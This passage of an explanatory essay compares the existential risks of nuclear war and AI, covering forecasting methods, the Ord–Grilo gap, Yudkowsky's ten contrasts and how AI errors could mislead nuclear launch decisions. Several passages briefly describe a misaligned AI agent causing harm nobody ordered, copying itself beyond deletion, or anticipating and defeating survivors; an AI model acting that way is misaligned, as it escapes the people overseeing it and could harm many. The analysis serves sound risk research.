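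The study shows that people who have thought hard about nuclear war expect modest procedural changes to help a good deal, but their estimates of how much these changes would reduce the risk are untested opinions. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars in question would begin.

### From one year to a century

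A yearly risk that sounds small can become large over a lifetime. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through one year without war is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one war is therefore about 63 per cent:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, which it almost certainly wouldn't. It also treats the 1 per cent as known. If the true yearly risk were equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, the average would still be 1 per cent, but the chance of war within a century would fall to about 47 per cent, because the century would probably be peaceful at the lower rate.

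The decades without nuclear war since 1945 are consistent with a very low yearly risk, but also with one high enough to make war almost certain within a century. Some tournament forecasters used the statistical "rule of three". If an event has not happened in *n* years and its yearly chance has been constant, one can be 95 per cent confident that this chance is below about 3/*n*. Roughly 81 years have passed since Nagasaki, which gives a ceiling of 3.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of war within a century would be about 98 per cent.

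Forecasters also disagreed about what to count. Those estimating the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity mostly started from zero past cases. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses, or excluded them because they happened during a world war. According to one team, these choices alone changed the estimate tenfold or more. Some tried to use near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis instead, but they had to guess how close each one had come to war, and some near misses may still be secret.

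### Why Ord and Grilo differ a millionfold

The chance of extinction by nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war causes extinction. If there were a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war in a century, and 1 such war in 1,000 ended in extinction, the risk would be 0.063 per cent. Two people who agree about the chance of war could still reach very different answers if they disagree about how likely a war is to cause extinction.

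Ord's 0.1 per cent over a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year. Grilo's figure is 1 in 169 billion a year, about 1.7 million times lower. Different estimates of the chance of nuclear war cannot explain a gap that large. Grilo puts the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war at 1.31 per cent, based on the Metaculus forecast of 29 per cent before 2050. Even if Ord thought such a detonation was certain every year, that would explain only a factor of 76.

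The next table shows where the gap arises if we combine Ord's figure with Grilo's chance of war. Ord did not present his estimate this way, so the 1 in 1,300 is inferred from his total.

| Step | Ord | Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear use in war | 1.31% (Grilo's figure) | 1.31% |
| Chance that it leads to the final catastrophe | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 24 million |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.8 billion |
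| Yearly risk after allowing for past wars | – | 1 in 169 billion |

About four of the six orders of magnitude come from the second row. Grilo built that number from two parts. The first is a 4.22 per cent chance that the world would be unable to grow enough food after a nuclear detonation in war. He estimated this by simulating a million cases, varying the number of warheads, the share that hit cities, and the amount of smoke each explosion would send high into the atmosphere. For smoke, he combined results from the Los Alamos team and its critics, which differed by a factor of 68. He counted the food supply as insufficient above about 84 million tonnes of soot, assuming that countries shared food fairly and wasted very little.

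The second part is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity would die out if the food supply were insufficient. Grilo chose this number because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in an ordinary year. This is the weakest step in the calculation, because a year of worldwide famine after a nuclear war would not be ordinary. Luke Oman, co-author of a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry an extinction risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Using Oman's range in Grilo's calculation, before any allowance for past wars, gives a yearly risk 10 to 100 times higher than Grilo's 1 in 1.8 billion, but still at least 180 times lower than Ord's.

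Part of the remaining gap may be because Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse, while Grilo estimated only near-term extinction. Grilo thinks collapse is very unlikely and expects that humanity would recover from it. Someone less confident about recovery could accept his extinction calculation and still think the existential risk is much higher.

The last two orders of magnitude come from statistics on past wars. Grilo took the years in which war killed the largest share of the world's population, fitted 111 types of curve to those shares, and used each curve to estimate the chance that war would kill everyone in a given year. The median estimate was about 1 in 16 trillion. He then took the geometric mean of this and his nuclear calculation (the square root of their product), which lowered the result by a factor of 93.

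One critic of this step had published a much higher estimate, which he now accepted was too high. He argued that older wars were a poor guide because machine guns, bombers and nuclear weapons had changed how destructive a war could be. He also thought 1 in 16 trillion was too small to believe, since it would take extraordinary evidence to move anyone from that figure to a risk worth worrying about. Grilo replied that the share of people killed in war showed no clear trend over six centuries, and that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy had fallen by 89 per cent since 1962.

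Another objection is that the median ignores how high the highest estimates are. One common type of curve, a power law, put the yearly risk of extinction by war at 0.0122 per cent, about 12 times Ord's figure for nuclear war. When Grilo averaged 33 of the curves, the risk was about 1 in 9 trillion, but adding a single high one raised it to about 6 in a million, close to Ord's figure. He considers it unreasonable to give one model so much influence, and points out that a power law must fail at the top of the scale because it treats a war that kills 80 billion people as possible. Both points are fair, but they do not justify confidence in the median. If the choice of average can change the answer by a factor of tens of millions, we cannot learn much about extinction from the record of past wars.

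Other assumptions produce estimates higher than Ord's. Another calculation also started with Metaculus forecasts, but used guesses about how well survivors would cope with ruined infrastructure and a changed climate. It put the chance of extinction from nuclear war this century at about 0.3 per cent.

### How good are the methods?

Disagreement on this scale is common in the field. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 claims about the probability of such events. In one case, two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

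The review rates each method on how well it uses the available evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, and how useful the results are for policy.

| Method | Example | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Ord | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Combining survey answers | 2008 conference survey | Medium | Low | Low |
| Simple models and past data | Grilo | Low | Low | Low |
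| Fault trees | – | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | – | Medium to high | High | Medium |

Individual judgement is quick and lets an expert weigh evidence that doesn't fit into a model, but readers often can't tell how the expert got from the evidence to the number. Estimates of existential risk from AI in Aird's database range from 0.05 to 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called his own estimate of about 10 per cent "kind of a random number".

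Surveys can cancel out individual errors, but only if people make different mistakes. Aird warns that many forecasters in the database had probably seen one another's estimates. A survey's result also depends on how it combines the answers. In July 2019, Metaculus users gave a median of 1 per cent for human extinction by 2100 but a mean of 8 per cent, because most thought it very unlikely while a minority were extremely worried.

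Grilo's calculation is useful because anyone can see its assumptions and change them. Beard and colleagues warn that people can mistake such clarity for objectivity. The size of Grilo's result, 5.93 in a trillion, depends mainly on the one-in-a-million guess and the choice of a median, so it is less precise than it looks.

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An accidental nuclear war might require a false alarm, a failure to recognise it as false, and an order to launch. The method is useful for finding places to intervene, but it handles connections between failures badly. For example, a crisis might make false alarms more likely and make officers quicker to believe them. Bayesian networks can represent such connections, but they require an estimate for each one. Beard and colleagues found no case where anyone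 had applied these networks directly to existential risk.

The reviewers recommend wider use of structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The tournament had some of these features, but it also had problems with recruitment. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The expert medians may therefore be higher than those of a typical group of specialists.

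The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. That is as large as the gap between Ord's and Grilo's estimates. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could change their answers by a factor of a hundred.

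Track records don't show which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute says it hopes some longer-range questions, which end in 2030, will show whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that measured how far skilled forecasters and experts differed about nuclear use and later escalation, partly to gauge how uncertain such forecasts are.

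### What no forecast can show

Nobody can confirm the probability a forecaster gives for a single unprecedented event. A weather forecaster who says "20 per cent" on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about twenty of them, but the question of whether a nuclear war happens by 2045 will be settled only once. If there is no war, the superforecasters' 1 per cent will look only slightly better than the experts' 5 per cent, because the two groups gave that outcome chances of 99 and 95 per cent. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack within ten years. There was no attack, but the experts may still have been right, because an event with a 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

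The historical record is also a biased guide to extinction risk. People can only study a past in which humanity survived, so they would find no extinction in it even if the danger had been high. Near misses can partly correct for this, but researchers have to judge how close those were.

A very wide range does not mean that a risk is small enough to ignore. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite a study that put the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001 and 7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. Over a century, that range implies anything from a 1 in 1,000 chance to near certainty. Rowe and Beard conclude that policymakers should not disregard the estimate, because nobody has been able to rule out the upper end, though policymakers may think too little is known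 for the estimate to matter.

Forecasts can also change the risks they estimate. Most of these figures assume that governments will keep trying to reduce the danger about as hard as they do now. If a frightening estimate led Russia and the United States to make accidental launches less likely, and no war followed, nobody could tell whether the estimate had been wrong or the precautions had prevented a war.

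## How do the two dangers differ, and which deserves effort first?

Forecasts can't settle which danger is greater, so people who argue about priorities also compare the technologies. The comparison matters even if the two dangers are equally likely, because a measure that limits one may not limit the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, many of which discuss where the analogy fails.

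### How the technologies differ

Physicists understand how a nuclear weapon works and can predict its yield, though they are much less sure how a war would unfold or how cities would burn. AI engineers are uncertain even about the system itself, because they train it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules. They often can't explain a particular answer or predict what a new model will be able to do. A treaty can cap each side at 1,550 warheads, a limit both sides understand, but nobody has a comparable unit for dangerous abilities in AI. The nearest substitute is the computing power used in training, which is a rough guide at best.

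A warhead does nothing until someone fires it, but a misaligned AI agent could do harm that nobody had ordered, because it can carry out a long task with little supervision. It is also easy to copy, because a trained model is a computer file. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risk of extinction by AI, points out that training a capable system takes far more computing power than running it. A company that had just trained one could therefore run many copies on the same machines. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a warhead, but nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy of a stolen model.

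A state that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both take large plants and specialised equipment, which foreign intelligence agencies can often find. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that advanced AI also depends on a scarce physical input, specialised chips, and that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Governments could try to track chips as they track uranium, but chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Controlling chips also helps much less after someone has stolen or published a trained model. One study in Hatz's review concludes, however, that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than nuclear inspections have been, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

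Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. A country can generate nuclear electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so suppliers can sell it fuel in return for a promise not to enrich. Klyman and Piliero call this a hard line. It is somewhat blurred in practice, since France extracts plutonium from its power stations' spent fuel, but AI has no such line. A model that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Restricting AI would therefore mean giving up many everyday benefits, whereas a state that gives up its warheads mainly loses whatever protection they provide.

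Governments own every nuclear weapon, while private companies lead in AI. According to Klyman and Piliero, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. In principle, nine leaders could agree on limits for all the world's warheads. An AI treaty would require governments to enforce the limits on companies with a great deal of money at stake as well. AI also changes faster. New START lasted 15 years without its main limits becoming obsolete, but an AI agreement that took a few years to negotiate might cover systems nobody used any more.

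Klyman and Piliero conclude that states should concentrate on limiting how they use AI, since they will struggle to limit who has it. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how American and Soviet forces behaved near each other without limiting their ships. In 1946 the United States proposed handing control of atomic technology to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, rivals will likewise reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage.

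### Yudkowsky's ten reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for over two decades, posted ten "obvious reasons" why AGI is a far more serious danger than nuclear weapons. Some concern how bad the worst outcome could be, and others how hard it would be to prevent or contain.

| Yudkowsky's reason, paraphrased | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity | Both |
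| They do not copy themselves | Control |
| They do not improve themselves | Both |
| Scientists understand how they work | Control |
| Scientists can calculate their power before use | Control |
| A realistic full exchange between two powers would not kill literally everyone | Severity |
| A full exchange would be unlikely to happen by accident, without any human decision | Control |
| The materials and factories are fairly easy to find | Control |
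| Making one does not let its maker deploy 100,000 immediately | Both |
| Politicians and leading scientists take the danger seriously | Control |

Only the sixth reason is purely about severity, and it agrees with the famine modelling. Superior intelligence and self-improvement would make the outcome worse because a hostile AGI could anticipate what survivors would do. Most of the list explains why people might fail to stop a dangerous AI. Those reasons matter even to someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone, because a system that is hard to understand, find and delete is also hard to govern when the worst it can do is cripple a power grid.

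The seventh reason is weaker than it sounds. A full exchange would normally require a human decision, but a false alarm can lead someone to make it. Smaller accidents can happen without any decision. *Nuclear weapons*, by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on socially useful careers, describes a 1961 accident in which two bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed.

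The tenth point is out of date, because heads of government now discuss AI risk and many leading scientists have signed warnings about it. Yudkowsky also gives politicians a lot of credit. They had seen what happened to Hiroshima, yet the world still built some 70,000 warheads. If such clear evidence led to so little restraint, a danger that is harder to picture may lead to even less. This supports his pessimism about AI but undermines the contrast he draws.

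The whole list also describes how bad AGI would be if someone built it and it turned hostile, with little about how likely that is. *ASI existential risk* quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, who doesn't see how superintelligent AI could lead to extinction and compares the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Ng could accept most of the ten contrasts and still put nuclear weapons first.

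Yudkowsky concludes from his ranking that allied nuclear countries should run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large AI training runs, a proposal quoted in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline goes further than he did. He later explained that he still supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons, and that the risk he meant was that the other country would start a nuclear war in response. Critics replied that a nuclear-armed state would not give in to such threats, so the policy could cause a war without stopping the AI. His proposal is hard to defend unless AGI is both close and very likely to kill everyone.

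### AI as a nuclear winter

In a 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare AI to nuclear winter. They think the usual analogy encourages people to treat a threat as all or nothing, a habit they argue drove some of the worst dynamics of the nuclear arms race. The present harms that concern them include disinformation, polarization driven by social media algorithms, and fake images and recordings that make it harder for citizens to agree on what is real.

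*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes a similar idea further by contrasting a "decisive" catastrophe, caused suddenly by an extremely powerful system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next. A fake video that would cause a day of confusion in a stable country might start a civil conflict in one where nobody trusted the courts or the press.

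The comparison with nuclear winter shows how indirect and uncertain the harm from AI might be, but it fits less well on prevention. Nuclear winter has an obvious trigger, nuclear war, which leaders can choose not to fight. Accumulating harm from AI has thousands of small causes, many of them profitable, and no single decision would avert it. The effects of nuclear winter are also easier to estimate. Climate researchers can calculate roughly how much a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but nobody can say how much distrust a society can tolerate before it breaks down.

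Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack write about today's AI, and Yudkowsky about systems that would surpass people, so both could be right. They still disagree about what to do now. If the harm is cumulative, governments should regulate products already on the market, whereas Yudkowsky wants them to stop companies from building the next generation.

### Persistent and transitional risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates state risks from step risks. A state risk continues as long as a condition lasts, so it adds up over time. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, natural dangers such as asteroids are typical examples. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Nuclear arsenals create a state risk, while building AGI is often given as the clearest example of a step risk.

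The difference explains why the ranking changes with the period. Suppose arsenals carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, and the arrival of AGI carries a single 10 per cent chance. These numbers are only for illustration. After *t* years, the accumulated risk from arsenals is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. It reaches 10 per cent when

*t* = ln 0.9 / ln 0.999 ≈ 105 years

Over the next five years, nuclear arsenals pose a risk of about 0.5 per cent, and AGI poses none if nobody builds it by then. Over 50 years that include the arrival of AGI, the risk is about 5 per cent from arsenals and 10 per cent from AGI. Over 300 years, the risk from arsenals is again the larger, at 26 per cent, if they still exist and are no safer. People who consider only this century will tend to favour work on AI and may overlook how long humanity could have to live with nuclear weapons.

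Neither danger fits its category perfectly. The yearly nuclear risk rises in a crisis and could rise permanently if arsenals grew. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, points out that the world can now afford far larger arsenals than it had in the Cold War. He puts the cost of an extra weapon at about $20 million. At that price, a tenth of a $700 billion annual military budget would buy 3,500 warheads, though not the missiles to carry them.

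AI may involve many risky steps instead of one, because each new generation of systems could behave in ways that the last did not. Some of the danger would also persist after AGI arrived. For example, if a terrorist could use a widely copied model to design a disease, the risk would last as long as copies existed.

### Could AI end the nuclear danger?

The essayist Arturo Macias sees the persistent danger from nuclear arsenals as a reason to build AGI quickly. He argues that financial, ecological and political crises can all lead to war, and that nuclear weapons can turn any such war into a disaster for all of civilization. If that danger doesn't shrink, he argues, an accident will eventually happen. He once hoped that trade and education would gradually make war between great powers pointless, but he lost confidence after Russia invaded Ukraine and Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership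 in China with his own rule. He thinks a superhuman AI could devise better political settlements than people can, and would have no national interest of its own. He concludes that AI probably lowers existential risk overall.

Macias believes humanity is already on the brink of destruction, which the research on nuclear winter doesn't support. When readers challenged him, he accepted that a first large nuclear war would not destroy humanity. He still thought that no open society would survive it, and that the survivors' descendants would one day face the same choice about AGI. He also assumes that an AGI would do what its makers wanted, which people who fear AGI doubt. Even a well-behaved system might not end nuclear rivalry. China would have little reason to trust a settlement designed by an American AI, and a government that built AGI first might prefer to use it to dominate its rivals.

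One reader agreed that a safe superintelligence could end the nuclear danger, but would gladly accept another decade of that danger to give safety researchers more time. On the illustrative numbers above, if AGI would end the nuclear risk as soon as it arrived, delaying it by ten years would add about 1 percentage point of nuclear risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AGI from 10 per cent to 9 per cent or less. Macias's case for speed therefore needs either a much higher nuclear risk or a strong reason to think that extra research would achieve almost nothing. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the further problem that very rapid AI progress could itself make nuclear war more likely.

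Macias also appeals to the apparent absence of alien civilizations. He reasons that an AI that destroyed its makers could spread across the galaxy, and we would expect to see signs of it. Nuclear war would leave no such signs, so their absence suggests that nuclear war is the more common way for civilizations to end. But we would also see no signs if intelligent life were extremely rare, so their absence is very weak evidence about either danger.

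### Where extra effort would help most

Charities and donors in the effective altruism movement often compare causes by scale (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how few resources it already receives) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would make). This test is more useful to a donor or a graduate choosing a career than to a government, which can work on both problems because negotiating missile limits and testing AI models rarely require the same people.

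Judged by scale, nuclear war has the stronger claim to effort if the main goal is to prevent deaths in the next few years, but people who care most about extinction usually put AI first. 80,000 Hours ranks nuclear security among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but below its top priorities, partly because it puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.01 per cent over a century. Grilo recommends that donors worried about extinction support AI work, and judge nuclear work by its ordinary costs and benefits.

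Neglectedness favours nuclear work, at least among private donors. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropy provides only about $30 million a year for it. The charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd points out in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* that the film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times as much, and that AI safety receives hundreds of millions. The gap looks smaller if government money is included. 80,000 Hours puts total spending on reducing nuclear risk at around $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality, so private donors provide roughly 3 per cent, and even a large percentage cut in their giving would barely change the total. Private money may still matter disproportionately, because it can pay for independent experts to criticise official policy. SoGive, which advises donors, heard strong arguments for such funding in 2020, but noted in a reply to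 Todd that several of the experts making them worked for organisations that depended on it.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to judge. Nuclear experts have specific proposals, such as a crisis communications network, but expect few governments to adopt them. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says nobody knows how well leaders could stop a nuclear war from escalating. It recommends paying particular attention to the largest wars, because the harm grows faster than the number of weapons used. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* argues instead for preventing nuclear wars of any size. For AI, researchers don't know whether the central technical problem has a solution, and progress could come quickly or not at all.

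Someone could consider AI a far greater danger than nuclear weapons and still want to restrict arsenals first, because governments could do that sooner than they could reduce the danger from AI.

### Shulman's point about indirect risk

Most comparisons of scale focus on whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. In a discussion of Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Shulman agreed that direct extinction was very unlikely, but argued that most of the existential risk comes from other effects of a war. Even without a nuclear winter, a nuclear war could wreck international cooperation and destroy liberal democracies that might not re-emerge. It could also lead states to release biological weapons while their victims were least able to respond. Or it could ruin Russia and the NATO countries, along with the supply chains for advanced chips, and leave China's government dominant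 just as AGI arrived, which Shulman thinks would make a permanent dictatorship much more likely.

Grilo replied that researchers have hardly studied how likely such a dictatorship would be, or how much it would matter which country built AGI. He would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to permanent control by AI this century were below 1 in 100 million. He also found it suspicious that the same projects would be best for preventing both immediate deaths and distant political harm. He argued that donors who mainly fear a permanent dictatorship should look for ways to prevent it directly.

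80,000 Hours has put the indirect existential risk at about ten times the direct risk. Commenting on its *Nuclear weapons safety and security*, Grilo objected that multiplying by ten should make little difference if the direct risk is as tiny as he thinks. But the routes Shulman describes don't start with near-extinction, so there is no reason to expect the indirect risk to shrink along with the direct one. If Grilo is right about direct extinction, the ratio may be far larger than ten. Grilo's complaint about the lack of research is harder to answer, because Shulman gives a plausible account of what a damaged world would do with AGI but no way to measure how likely it is.

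Despite his point, Shulman has favoured giving nuclear projects unrelated to AI less than 1 per cent of what he would give AI work, because he sees AI risks as larger and nearer and thinks exceptionally effective nuclear projects are scarce.

Projects that reduce both dangers are harder to rank this way. One reader of 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* profile tentatively guessed that AI might be involved in most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years, but admitted having little basis for a number. If that is roughly right, a donor could address both dangers by funding work to keep AI from causing a nuclear war.

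## How could AI mislead the people who decide on nuclear use?

AI could help start a nuclear war without controlling a weapon. Leaders rely on information from other people, and AI now produces or filters some of it. A 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that AI could not at present cause nuclear use because command systems have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). RAND added that this could change if AI entered the "decision chain", which starts with the people and machines that supply information.

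In October 2026 the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Thorne takes the same view in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. He thinks it would be enough for a system to be wrong and the people in charge to believe it.

### One crisis, from first alert to order

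Suppose that American and Chinese ships have exchanged fire near Taiwan. This crisis is invented, but it follows the American launch procedure.

An analyst asks a chatbot to summarise several hundred intercepted messages about Chinese missile units. The messages describe an exercise, but the summary says the units are preparing to fire. The claim goes into the morning briefing, which doesn't mention the chatbot.

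That night a satellite detects several bright heat sources in western China. A program that distinguishes missile launches from fires and reflections labels them missiles, with 97 per cent confidence. The officers on duty have read the briefing, so the label seems credible. In the emergency conference, planning software lists three responses, ranked by how much of the Chinese arsenal each would destroy. Waiting is not on the list because it would destroy nothing. While the president reads, an aide sees a fake video spreading online in which Xi Jinping seems to announce that war has begun.

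The president orders a launch. People made every decision. Perhaps none of the four errors would have persuaded them alone, but each seemed to confirm the others.

They also have different causes. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the risks of a state's own use of AI from the risk that an adversary will use AI to interfere with its command system or feed its leaders disinformation. In the invented crisis, the summary, the label and the list are America's own mistakes, while the video could come from an enemy or a prankster. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* offers a test for all such cases: whether leaders would launch when they would have held back with a full picture of events.

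### Automation bias and false agreement

The officers who accepted the 97 per cent label showed automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's output. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook a real problem because the machine gave no alert.

Fluent text, like a precise number, can make a wrong answer seem reliable. Thorne and his colleagues found in one experiment that non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. Warning officers are specialists, so they should do better with sensor data, but a president who reads a summary of that data is more like the non-specialists in the experiment.

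Pressure makes careful checking less likely. In a 2020 chapter on nuclear decisions, Slovic and Lin explain that people can reason deliberately, but fast, intuitive reactions dominate their thinking. Those reactions helped our ancestors survive and still work well in ordinary life, but Slovic and Lin think they may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

A list of options can mislead even if every item on it is accurate. A bad option makes the one beside it look better, so a "limited" strike that would kill a million people may seem moderate next to one that would kill fifty million. Slovic has studied "psychic numbing", in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Planning software that shows deaths as one column among several could make this worse, though a paper briefing could do the same.

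False agreement is a separate problem, and it can defeat the American practice of checking one kind of sensor against another. Suppose that satellites and radars each mistake a harmless event for an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their faults are unrelated, both will misread the same event about once in a million cases:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If one program interprets the data from both sensors, a single fault in that program could make both readings wrong. The chance of a double error could then be close to 1 in 1,000. The screens would still show two confirmations, so the officers would have no sign that a double error had become up to a thousand times more likely. Similarly, three advisers who have each asked the same chatbot about China's intentions may seem to offer three independent opinions.

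War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about automation. The plane's flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so one bad reading could make it push the plane's nose down. The pilots fought the software until they crashed, so the accidents are poor evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. But they show why a system that can kill people needs a second, independent source of data.

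### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of someone rejecting a machine's warning is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the early warning centre, did not know that, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

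He later explained that he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also admitted that he had been far from certain.

Tensions between the United States and the Soviet Union were already high. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire that year, and earlier that month Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, an incoming attack probably required immediate retaliation under prevailing doctrine, and Petrov relied more on instinct than on formal protocol.

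Petrov's story shows that a person can ask whether a warning makes sense, and not only whether the equipment is working, but it doesn't show that people usually do. Petrov himself thought that a different officer might have reported an attack. We admire his judgement partly because we know he turned out to be right. His reasoning could have been wrong, since an enemy might have fired a few missiles first to disable Soviet communications.

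It is also unclear whether Petrov alone prevented a war. The nuclear security analyst Erin Dumbacher believes he did in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay carried by QOSHE. But if Petrov had reported an attack, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to believe him and order a response, and the radars would have kept showing nothing. Nobody can know whether they would have launched anyway.

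According to Brookings, no one knows whether an AI system would have concluded, as Petrov did, that the warning was false. A program that applied Soviet doctrine to the satellite data would have raised the alarm, but one that also used the radar data and an estimate of how many missiles a real attack would need might have rejected the warning faster than he did.

Petrov doubted the warning partly because he knew the system was unreliable. If an AI system had been right for twenty years, the officer monitoring it would have much less reason to doubt it when it failed.

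### Could AI reduce false alarms?

AI could well make warning systems better. Image-recognition software could compare a bright spot with the position of the sun, the cloud cover and the normal path of a missile, which might have exposed the 1983 error within seconds. It also doesn't get tired, and if it did the first analysis in seconds rather than minutes, leaders would have more time to think.

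It would help to know how often an alarm from such a system would be real. Suppose that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years and that the system always detects it. Suppose also that the system gives a false alarm once in ten years, or 100 times in 1,000 years. Then the chance that any given alarm is real is

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent

Now suppose that AI makes false alarms ten times rarer. There would be ten in 1,000 years, and the chance that an alarm is real would be

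1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent

With these illustrative numbers, the better system raises far fewer false alarms, which by itself improves safety. But about ten in eleven of its alarms are still false, and people will be more inclined to believe them because they have seen so few. If officials became more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm, the better system would make an accidental war more likely. A tenfold increase seems large for officers who train for false alarms, but it is easier to imagine for a leader who has never seen an alarm before.

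The illustration also assumes that AI would work as well in a crisis as in normal times. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Engineers can train a system on decades of test flights, satellite launches and forest fires, but nobody has recorded a nuclear attack by one great power on another. In a crisis, a rival might scatter its mobile missiles, put bombers in the air and jam sensors. Because these actions would be rare in the training data, the system would be least reliable when leaders needed it most.

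In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) accepts that AI can make maintenance and operational planning more efficient, but warns that some of its risks are inherent in machine learning. The benefits are easiest to obtain in tasks with plenty of past examples, such as predicting when a pump will fail, where a program can learn from thousands of failed pumps.

Former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* whether better data would reduce nuclear risk or only make escalation faster and harder to follow. Much depends on how people use the minutes that AI saves. They could check the warning or call the other side, but military planners might instead treat faster analysis as a reason to expect a faster decision.

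Dumbacher wants people to keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent hallucinations (confident but false output) and spoofing. A less restrictive rule would let AI look for reasons to doubt a warning but never issue warnings itself. This rule would have helped in 1983, but it could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack, so military commanders may not accept it.

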